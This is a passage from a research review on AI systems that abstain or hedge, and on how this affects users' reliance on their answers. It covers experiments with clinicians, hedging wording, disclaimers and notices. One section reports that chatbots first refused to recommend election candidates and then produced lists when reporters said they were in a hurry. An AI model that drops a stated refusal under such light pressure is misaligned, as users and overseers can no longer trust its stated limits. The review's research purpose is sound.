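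None of the advice was wrong, so the experiment's closest measure of over-reliance was how often people accepted advice they didn't need. When self-perceived experts had already chosen one good option and the AI recommended the other, they gained nothing by switching. Abstention seemed to increase their acceptance of advice less in these cases than when their first choice was wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues think this suggests that abstention may encourage appropriate reliance. But neither increase was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the data are too limited to show that the two increases differ.

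If acceptance of false advice rose in the same proportion as acceptance of sound advice did among self-perceived experts, an abstention method would have to remove more than about 28% of false answers to break even. Acceptance of false advice may rise less than that, because people may still reject advice that conflicts with what they know.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments with AI systems differ in almost every respect that could matter.

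| | What the system withheld | False answers among those given | What users were told or shown | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Suggestions on ambiguous phrases | None | The software had reached no decision | No clear difference in trust |
| Do and Geyer | Every labelled error | None labelled | Marks where text was missing | More trust |
| Nahar and colleagues | True and false answers equally | Half | A short reason, or none | No clear difference in rated accuracy |
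| Wolczynski and colleagues | Sound advice, at random | None | The AI advises only when it is highly valuable | More acceptance among self-perceived experts only |

None of these studies tested the situation in the opening example, where a method removes some but not all errors and users overestimate how many it removes. Only Nahar and colleagues included both abstentions and known false answers, and the refusals in their study did not lower the error rate.

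One likely reason the results differ is what people knew about the system's policy. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the system would give only valuable advice and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test on the instructions, while Nahar and colleagues announced no policy. The headline studies fit this pattern, since the effect was much larger in the one that explained how the checking worked. But that study also used a more visible label, labelled a larger share of the false headlines and measured sharing instead of belief, so the explanation may not have caused the larger effect.

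Telling people that a system gives advice selectively doesn't seem to be enough by itself to change how often they accept its advice. Wolczynski and colleagues compared self-perceived experts who had read about selective advice with those who had not, and found no clear difference in acceptance before the first abstention. The comparison included few people, so it could have missed a moderate effect. If the finding is right, people respond to such a policy only once they have seen the system follow it.

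The experiments also measured different things, and attitudes and behaviour didn't always change together. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people trusted the system more when it omitted errors but checked the source just as often. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-perceived experts accepted more advice from the abstaining system but showed no clear sign of having more confidence in its recommendations. The unchanged accuracy ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment are therefore better evidence of what people would say about the answers than of what they would do with them.

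Opposite effects on different users could also have cancelled out. Wolczynski and colleagues would have found no effect if they had looked only at the average. Neither Papenmeier and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues divided people by how much they thought they knew about the subject, so both could have missed such effects. This seems less likely in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, since few people would consider themselves experts at guessing whether a vague phrase describes a jacket.

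In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, acceptance rose among the people who thought they knew most. Under Bayes' rule, abstention should instead have the most influence on people with no firm view of their own, who are more likely to be novices. Suppose that an abstention method withholds half of all false answers and no right ones. Seeing that the system answered should then raise someone's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to 67%, but only from 95% to about 97% for someone who was already fairly sure. This mismatch, along with the lack of any clear increase in participants' confidence in the AI, suggests that they weren't reasoning that a selective adviser must be more accurate.

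Wolczynski and colleagues think that abstention saved self-perceived experts mental effort, because weighing each recommendation against their own judgement becomes tiring and an AI that sometimes abstains gives them fewer to weigh. In a questionnaire after the last decision, these participants rated the effort of dealing with the AI's advice at 2.1 out of 5 if it sometimes abstained and 2.6 if it didn't. Other participants averaged 2.8 either way, perhaps because an abstention left them to make a hard decision alone.

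The evidence that this relief made people accept more advice is weaker. The researchers estimated that reduced effort raised acceptance among self-perceived experts by about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference. They also measured effort only at the end, so people may have found the AI less tiring because they were accepting more of its advice.

If saving effort does make people more receptive, it could do so even when abstentions are unrelated to accuracy, as in this experiment. Confident users might then accept a larger share of false answers from a system that abstained at random, even though abstaining didn't make its remaining answers more accurate.

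## How people treat the questions a system declines

When a system declines a question, the user still has to decide what to do and may get it wrong. Developers usually estimate how often this happens by simulation. They separately collect people's and the AI's answers to the same questions, then calculate how the two would perform as a team. Wherever the system would have abstained, they use the answer the person gave alone.

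This method assumes that people who see an abstention decide exactly as they would without the system. But an abstention might change what the man on warfarin decides. When the assistant declines to say whether a herbal tea affects his drug, he could take the reply as a warning, or he could conclude that there is no known problem and drink the tea.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in the United States, most of them doctors. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to give the standard treatment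 for it, such as antibiotics for pneumonia.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave every possible cause a score from 0 to 100. About half of the clinicians saw all the scores. For the rest, the researchers withheld 28 of the 135 scores and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. They used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so about 90% of the 28 were wrong. A real abstention method would be much less accurate at identifying wrong scores.

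The table covers only the decisions that those 28 scores concerned.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

A simulation would have predicted that withholding the scores would raise treatment accuracy from 50% to 62%, but it rose only to 55%. Showing clinicians that the model had abstained, instead of showing them its mostly wrong scores, prevented nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

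The evidence against the assumption is weaker than these figures suggest. The shortfall in treatment accuracy, 55% compared with 62%, could be due to chance, although the rise in missed treatments is statistically significant. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had named in advance as their main outcome, recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this could also be due to chance.

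The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones. But where the scores remained visible, the same clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments than they had without AI (11% compared with 15%). If they had generally treated less as the survey went on, this would probably have shown up there too, unless the mostly correct scores hid it.

Clinicians still did better overall with the system than without it, and best when it withheld its worst scores. Combining the 28 withheld scores and the 107 others, weighted by the number in each group, gives a treatment accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the worst scores withheld. This is despite clinicians seeming to have handled the withheld cases worse than they would have alone.

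### Abstention read as "nothing found"

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have a disease when the model gave no score for it. They may also have been influenced by availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. If the screen showed a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, the clinician would have thought of heart failure more readily.

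The researchers had tried to prevent the first problem. Before continuing, clinicians in the abstention group had to choose what a deferral meant from three options. The correct answer was that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should judge for themselves. But people can choose the right definition and still be influenced by a deferral later, and the researchers say they can't be certain that everyone understood.

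The two explanations lead to different predictions. If clinicians treat a declined answer as a negative finding, they should miss more treatments regardless of the other scores. If the visible scores distract them, they should miss more when another disease has a high score than when the other scores are low. The published results don't include this comparison, so they can't show which explanation is right.

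The lack of an output can be evidence for or against a disease, depending on when the system withholds one. A program that displays a warning whenever it finds a drug interaction gives some reassurance when it displays nothing. But when a system abstains because it is unsure, the missing answer can mean that disease is more likely. Suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia, and a well-calibrated model withholds its estimate whenever it falls between 35% and 65%. A patient whose estimate the model withholds is then much more likely than average to have pneumonia. Clinicians who are used to warning systems might easily mistake the missing estimate for reassurance.

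Clinicians who had used decision support tools before may have been less affected. Among the 181 who had never used one in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was 2 points higher. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory and didn't test it for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more doctors, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

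Longer medical training didn't seem to help. The rate of missed treatments rose by 11 points among doctors and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

### When people know only that the AI deferred

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that an abstention message can help. The researchers asked 198 people to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. They used 80 photographs on which an AI model had been unsure enough to defer, chosen so that the model's best guess was right for exactly half.

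Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. People were right 61.9% of the time with only the note and 58.4% of the time with no message, a small difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A simulation based on people's unaided answers would therefore have slightly underestimated their accuracy when they saw only the note.

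Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they couldn't check this because they didn't record how long people took. The clinicians' ratings offer some indirect support, since they rated cases as slightly harder when the model had abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI). But the clinicians still missed treatments. Perhaps a second look helps more with finding a distant gazelle than with deciding whether someone has pneumonia.

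In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had people identify objects in distorted pictures that an AI had passed on to them, and found no clear effect of knowing that the AI had chosen the pictures. People who knew were right 84.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 83.7%. With 196 participants in three groups, the margin of error on this difference is about 4 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the wildlife study.

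| | What the system withheld | What people saw | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Some of three scores per patient | "The model defers to you", next to the other scores | Earlier cases without AI | More missed treatments |
| Bondi and colleagues | The only prediction | A note that the model had deferred | Photographs with no message | Slightly higher accuracy |
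| Hemmer and colleagues | The only prediction | A notice that the AI had passed the picture on | The same kind of pictures, with no notice | No clear difference |

The results may differ because the number of outputs differed. Someone who gets no prediction at all has no other output to compare the silence with, so availability bias can't arise. The clinicians saw a gap next to scores that looked authoritative. If this is the reason, partial answers from a chatbot could be riskier than full refusals. An assistant might describe two side effects of ibuprofen in detail and say only that it can't judge a third, and the man on warfarin might then worry about the first two and forget the third.

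How people treat a declined question may also depend on what the message implies. A note that a model has deferred on a photograph suggests that the photograph is difficult, but gives no clue about whether it contains an animal. A missing score in a list of diseases, however, can look like a negative result.

The wildlife study could also have missed a tendency to read the system's silence as a negative finding. If the note had made people slightly more likely to answer "no animal", they would have missed more animals but made fewer mistakes on empty photographs. Because the two kinds of photograph were about equally common, these changes could have cancelled out in overall accuracy, the measure used in the main results.

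The studies also differ in their comparison groups. In the wildlife study, the people who saw no message were still working with an AI, and messages had appeared on other photographs. Only the clinicians' experiment compared abstention with work done before any AI was involved. In the laptop and jacket experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, everyone had the assistant, so it provides no comparison with unassisted work.

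### Answering before the system does

The problem largely disappears if people commit to an answer before they learn whether the system will abstain. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would break the conditions of their release. In the groups that got occasional advice, each person gave an estimate first. The system then either showed its own estimate, which the person could adopt, or showed nothing, and the first estimate stood. An abstention therefore could not change the decision it applied to, although it might affect how carefully people approached the next one.

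One version of the system had learned from earlier data when its advice was likely to help, and gave advice in 37% of cases. Its users scored 0.781 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. People who always got advice after their first estimate scored 0.770, and people who never got any scored 0.719.

In the same experiment, people accepted 31% of the system's advice, by Noti and Chen's measure, when they always got it and 74% when the system chose when to give it. Good timing can't be the main reason for the difference, because people accepted 68% of the advice from a version that gave it at random times. In that group, 57% of people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the system's, so some of the advice they accepted must have been no more accurate than their own estimates. Their final estimates were no more accurate on average than those of people who always got advice.

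This is a much larger rise in acceptance than Wolczynski and colleagues found among self-perceived experts, and it appeared across a whole group. But the task was quite different. People were estimating an uncertain risk in steps of 10 percentage points, and few of them could have had firm views about a stranger's chance of reoffending.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

People may do badly on the questions a system declines even if they ignore the abstention, because these questions are often hard for people too. In the wildlife study, people who didn't see the model's prediction were right about 66% of the time on photographs the model had classified correctly, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, on those it had got wrong. A photograph gives both people and models little evidence when the animal is far away, camouflaged or half out of the frame.

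Developers who assume that people are as accurate on declined questions as they are on average will therefore overestimate how many of those questions people get right. Suppose someone answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly without help, and a system declines 200 of them. At the same rate, the person would get 160 of the 200 right. If the declined questions are harder and the person gets only half of them right, the number is 100, and a simulation that assumed 80% accuracy would undercount errors by 60. Better simulations avoid this by using people's own answers to the declined questions.

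The overlap also explains why it can be harmful to show people a prediction that the system was about to withhold. When Bondi and colleagues showed the model's prediction without saying that it had deferred, accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on the photographs that the model had right and fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on those it had wrong. Whether the prediction was right or wrong, roughly one in six of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the model agreed with it after seeing the prediction. The harm was greater than the benefit because, without a message, about half of people correctly disagreed with the model when it was wrong, while only about a third mistakenly disagreed when it was right.

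The questions a system finds difficult aren't always difficult for people. Hemmer and colleagues trained their AI on people's earlier answers as well as the correct ones, so that it could pass on the pictures that people were likely to get right. Participants were right on about 84% of those pictures, while the AI would have been right on only 60%. Another group, who worked on a random selection of pictures without AI, were right 67% of the time. The large improvement came from giving people pictures that suited them, whether or not they knew an AI had chosen them.

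A language model that abstains because its confidence is low has no information about whether the user can answer the question. Many of the facts behind such abstentions, such as the effect of a rare herb on warfarin, will be obscure to users too. The user may be in a much better position than the system, however, when the question lacks a detail the user can supply. If an assistant declines to calculate a dog's dose of prednisone because the question doesn't give the dog's weight, the owner can weigh the dog.

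### What chatbot users do next

In most of these experiments, people had to answer immediately and by themselves. Someone using a chatbot can rephrase the question until the model answers, try a less cautious system, search the web, ask a person or give up. No published study appears to have measured how often people do each of these after a chatbot declines a question for lack of knowledge.

The closest evidence concerns unsatisfactory replies in general. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, along with the students' accounts of what they had wanted and whether they got it. By those accounts, 45 of the conversations failed. Some students kept trying, and students sent an average of 6.1 messages in the failed conversations, compared with 3.1 in the successful ones. Others gave up, and one finished the programming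 work without ChatGPT. One wrote that they got frustrated and went back to simple tasks they knew it could do well.

Only one of the 45 failures involved a refusal or a limit on what ChatGPT could do. In that case, a student wanted a solution that worked within Google Docs. The students also chose which conversations to submit, so the study can't show how common refusals are or how people usually respond to them.

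People also often try again in *WildChat*, a much larger public set of real conversations with chatbots. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), about 31% of the user messages in it repeat an earlier request, or 43% of those after the first in a conversation. The repeated requests usually include some feedback on what was wrong. But these figures cover every reason for trying again, including factual errors and dull poems.

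Users have a reason to keep asking after a model declines, since people rate refusals as less satisfying than even false answers. They also have a fair chance of succeeding, because small changes in a prompt can change whether a model abstains. If each new wording has a 20% chance of getting an answer, independently of the others, three attempts will produce at least one answer about half the time.

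Users who rephrase declined questions can undo much of what an abstention method achieves. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the system declined 150, and 69 of the answers it withheld were false. Suppose that users rephrase these 150 questions and get a third of the true answers and a third of the false ones. They receive 23 more false answers, which raises the total from 51 to 74. Of the 50 extra answers, 46% are false, compared with 6% of the rest, but users see no sign of this difference. A developer who tests each question only once would count all 150 as abstentions.

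Switching to another system could have a similar effect if the same questions are difficult for that system. Searching the web might lead to a better answer, or to the same unreliable pages the model was trained on. The harm depends on what people find and how carefully they check it, and a log of conversations with the first system would record none of this.

Giving up can be the best response when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. In the film trivia experiments, people rarely gave up if they had an AI that always answered. An AI that sometimes said "I don't know" might make its users more willing to give up, but nobody seems to have tested this.

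## What users should be told about an abstention method

The man on warfarin had to guess why the assistant declined two of his questions and how much to trust its answer to the third. The developer could explain both, but an explanation can also backfire, for example by persuading him that the system is more careful than it is.

### What triggers abstention and what gets past it

A notice could start by explaining when the system abstains. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, such an explanation made no clear difference until people had seen the AI abstain. With longer use, people may draw stronger conclusions.

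*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial of AVA, an assistant that answers policy questions from a library of World Bank reports. More than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries took part. Before AVA answers, a second model scores the draft on how many of its claims the reports support and how well independent sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA replies that it doesn't know, gives a brief reason and suggests other ways to ask the question.

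One of the 20 interviewed users concluded of AVA, "It does not fabricate." In the final survey, 82% of 118 users agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy. That trust may have been deserved, since the interviewees reported no mismatches between AVA's claims and its sources. But they checked only some of the claims, and the researchers measured neither AVA's error rate nor how many false answers people accepted. Karnatak and colleagues expect some errors to remain, and warn that people may stop checking a system that is usually right.

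AVA's check compares drafts with the reports, so it can't remove errors that come from the reports. A user who knows only that AVA abstains when the evidence is insufficient may not realize this. Users should therefore be told both what triggers an abstention and what the check misses, for example, "This check doesn't detect mistakes in the documents themselves."

Even people trained in AI can be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had none. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. But if errors still lowered scores after the course, one sentence in a notice is unlikely to prevent that.

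### The remaining error rate

"Some answers may be wrong" could mean one error in 1,000 answers or one in five. A count, such as "about 6 in 100 answers are still wrong", lets users weigh the risk of error against the stakes.

In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only if more than about 8.9% of answers were false. A user who believes the rate is 12% has reason to stop checking on learning that it is 6%, while one who believes it is 3% already has no reason to check and still has none. Telling users the true rate can therefore reduce checking, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked faster with the more accurate AI. This is a problem if someone other than the user bears part of the loss. If the loss from a false answer were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to about 0.9%, and both users should check.

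A single error rate can hide large differences between subjects. Suppose a system gives 900 answers about history, of which 27 are false, and 100 about drug interactions, of which 33 are false. Its overall error rate is 6%, but 33% of its answers about drug interactions, which could hurt a user, are wrong. The error rate should also be a share of the answers given, not of all questions asked.

Users need the error rate for their chatbot and the kind of question they are asking, because an overall average can be much lower. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In October, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. On voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, 13.9% were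 wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. For Claude, about one in three answers on voting was wrong or outdated. When asked how to vote in one Michigan district, it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

### Where the method is active

Anthropic, which develops Claude, responded that some key safeguards may not have been active because the testers had partly used its developer interface. The testers said they had compared this interface with Claude's website and found similar results.

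Both statements could be true. If the results were similar, either the safeguards were active in both places or they did little to prevent these errors. NPR gives no figures for the testers' internal comparison and doesn't say whether the safeguards included an abstention method.

Users could be unable to tell from a model's name whether an abstention method is active. A developer might run the method in its own app but not in the interface that other companies use to build products, such as a pharmacy's app. Each product therefore needs its own notice, with an error rate measured in that product.

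A notice must also remain true when users persist after a refusal. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, and all of them declined at first. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini supplied one. The testers call such responses "leaky refusals". The refusals were for neutrality rather than lack of knowledge, but a notice saying that the chatbots don't recommend candidates would have been false after two or three messages.

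### Marks and hedges on individual answers

A mark on each answer might show the man which answers to doubt, which a general notice can't do. A chatbot that applies its abstention method to medicine but not to travel could mark the answers that went through the method. In the headline research, labelling verified headlines as true stopped readers from giving unlabelled ones extra credit. But users could take a "checked" mark to mean "correct", when it would mean only that the answer scored above the threshold. A mark reading "Compared with two medical references" would be more informative and imply less.

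A system can also mark doubtful words within an answer. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a study in which people used a language model to research cars. Highlighting the words to which the model had assigned a low probability more than doubled people's accuracy. In a study of programmers, the same kind of highlighting made no clear difference, but highlighting the code most likely to need editing helped. Highlighting may work best when it shows users what they need to fix.

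The simplest mark of uncertainty is a hedge. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested verbal hedges, because people often misread numerical expressions of uncertainty. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

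| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 35.3% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% |
| Same answer as the AI when it was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, apparently because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI, nearly all of whom searched the web. However, the AI was wrong half the time, so it couldn't have helped much.

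The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's original worry that a model's caution makes people believe its unhedged answers. One participant reasoned this way: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The next table shows how often people accepted wrong answers with and without a hedge.

| Wrong answers accepted | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Group with first-person hedges | 48.0% | 56.4% |
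| Group with impersonal hedges | 52.0% | 67.2% |
| Group whose AI never hedged | – | 67.0% |

People accepted unhedged wrong answers no more often from an AI that sometimes hedged than from one that never did. This is some of the most direct evidence against the worry, but as in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the hedges were random, so people had no good reason to trust the unhedged answers more. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and each person in the hedging groups saw only about two unhedged wrong answers. People accepted slightly more unhedged right answers from the AIs that hedged (about 93% and 95%) than from the one that never did (88.5%), so a small increase in trust is possible.

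Impersonal hedges mainly affected the answers they were attached to. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points, but also of right answers by 12. First-person hedges made a smaller difference between hedged and unhedged answers, and seem to have made people more cautious about the AI in general. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the AI in future, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid such hedges.

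*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a later study, found little effect from tentative wording. It asked 115 people to rate 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever, and people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice. But the replies differed in accuracy and disclaimers as well as tone, the researchers didn't randomise the order of the replies, and participants only said what they would do. This is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment in which people chose answers.

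### A reason or a question instead of an answer

If a system abstains without giving a reason, users will guess at one. Kim and colleagues asked people why the AI sometimes expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen it hedge, 102 thought it had been unable to answer that particular question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to appear thoughtful, and people who believe this have little reason to check the answer.

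Most abstentions in the AVA trial happened because the library was small. With about 50 reports, AVA abstained on 40% to 70% of queries. After the World Bank team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, the rate fell below 10%, although the threshold for abstaining stayed the same. A user who took frequent abstentions as a sign of care would have thought AVA had become less careful. A message such as "Our library has no report on this" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

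Giving reasons can also make abstentions easier to accept, as Nahar and colleagues found when refusals were rare. AVA's users still disagreed about its abstentions. One called "I don't know" half of the answer, another found it rude, and a third said that repeated abstentions would send them to Google. A fourth reworded queries until AVA answered. Suggesting a rewording helps when the first query was unclear, but it also encourages repeated attempts, which can let false answers through.

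In medicine, the message should also make clear that no answer doesn't mean no danger, since clinicians missed more treatments when a model deferred.

If the question leaves out a fact the user knows, such as a dog's weight, the system can ask for it instead of abstaining. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues found in *Is That Clear?* (2026) that people looked less closely at answers that followed such questions.

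Each of 180 participants received three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and a list of requirements for each. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three responses each person received broke one requirement, for example by offering delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be in place within one.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
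|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

By these figures, clarifying questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of faulty responses before users accepted fewer of them in total.

Carelessness doesn't explain all of the extra acceptance. The assistant used people's answers to tailor its response, while people who were asked no questions got options that matched their preferences only by chance, so they had more good reasons to ask for changes. Of the people who were asked no questions, 38% pointed out the broken requirement, compared with 30% of those who were asked questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

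People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of responses with a fault in a part it had asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Someone who has just said that they want to install a lock themselves may be pleased to see that choice in the plan and miss a late delivery. The assistant could reduce this risk by listing the original requirements next to its answer, though the experiment didn't test that.

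### Warnings that people stop noticing

Many chatbots display a standing warning that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's wording, which also tells people to check important information. The study gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw a reply attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

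The paper's title overstates its result. The students followed so little of the advice that the warning had little room to reduce it, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. The cases were also ambiguous, so following the advice was not clearly a mistake. A warning might do more for people who accept 70% or 80% of false answers.

Some people may find a warning reassuring. Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people for *The Transparency Trap* and reports that some took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. The disclaimer's position made no clear difference to how much people said it had influenced them. However, that measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as everyone else.

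Repeated disclaimers plausibly become less effective. Todkar cites earlier research on warning fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to familiar warnings, but the survey didn't vary how often people saw a disclaimer. The direct evidence on AI disclaimers is therefore much weaker than the frequent claim that users ignore them would suggest.

O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that some companies have stopped using medical disclaimers altogether. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell that this will make people worry less about false medical advice. If standing warnings have little effect, dropping them may do little harm, but it removes a chance to tell users something more useful.

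In the hedging experiment, people drew on their own web search for 34% of answers when the AI had used a first-person hedge, compared with 23% when it hadn't. A more specific cue to check may work better. Kim and colleagues, whose later experiment used the fictional assistant Theta, suggest that software could detect contradictions in an answer and highlight them, which would direct the reader to a particular fault.

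Users who notice a problem may still not act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, and sometimes accepted false information even after hesitating. A cue therefore needs to make checking easy, for instance by linking to the relevant line of the ibuprofen leaflet.

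### Learning from feedback

People can also learn how reliable a system is by finding out when it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants then said whether they thought the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged the AI correctly.

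For one group, the AI overstated its confidence. The share of its wrong answers that these participants believed fell from 62% in the first ten rounds to 19% in the last ten, and their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. People also learned to correct for an AI that understated its confidence. They had more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of the group given that AI never learned the pattern.

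Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the equation

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)),

where *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. The number *b* represents general trust in the AI, and *w* represents how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to how far the estimate was from the truth. At the start, people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen from about 0.6 to −1.9, so the same statement meant a chance of only about 13%.

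Users of an abstaining system would learn much more slowly than people did in the experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time and people saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. At an error rate of 6%, a user would have to check more than 400 answers to see that many. Users would also learn nothing about answers they didn't check, and usually wouldn't see the drafts that the system withheld. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all.

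Developers could speed this up by showing new users the model's answers to past questions whose correct answers are known, including some false answers that the abstention method missed. These would be labelled as false before anyone could act on them, unlike false answers planted in live use. The dot experiment suggests that people could learn from such practice, but it doesn't show whether the learning would last or transfer to their own questions.

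### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with accuracy and over-reliance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers to give deployers, the organisations that use a system, instructions stating the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it and what may affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias.

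These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by EU safety law. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. They include telling people that they are dealing with an AI, but not telling them how often it is wrong.

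A general chatbot that someone asks about ibuprofen will often fall outside the high-risk rules. Even where they apply, Article 13 puts the accuracy figure in the instructions for deployers, which the user may never see. Kim and colleagues advise regulators not to require the same uncertainty wording for every system until there is more research, because small differences in wording can change its effect.

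In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, since revised, the Food and Drug Administration recommended describing how the software works and how well it performed in testing, and pointing out missing or unusual patient data. The agency also warned about automation bias, especially in urgent decisions. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, such as the assistant that the man consults.

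### A sample notice

A notice for a medicines assistant might read as follows. The error count is invented.

> This assistant declines a question when it can't find enough support for an answer. Some of the answers it does give are still wrong, sometimes because its sources are wrong. When we tested this app in November 2026, about 6 in 100 of its answers about combining medicines were wrong. We recommend asking a pharmacist before you combine medicines.

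The evidence for each sentence is uneven, and nobody has tested the notice as a whole.

- *When it declines.* AVA's users found explanations of this kind useful for judging what the system could answer. It is untested whether this sentence leads people to accept more false answers once they have seen the assistant abstain.
- *No answer doesn't mean no risk.* An explanation beforehand didn't stop clinicians from missing treatments, so the sentence should appear next to each abstention as well as in the notice. Whether it works there is untested.
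- *What the method misses.* Checking an answer against sources can't remove errors in the sources, and at least one AVA user seems to have trusted the check too broadly. The effect of this sentence on reliance is untested.
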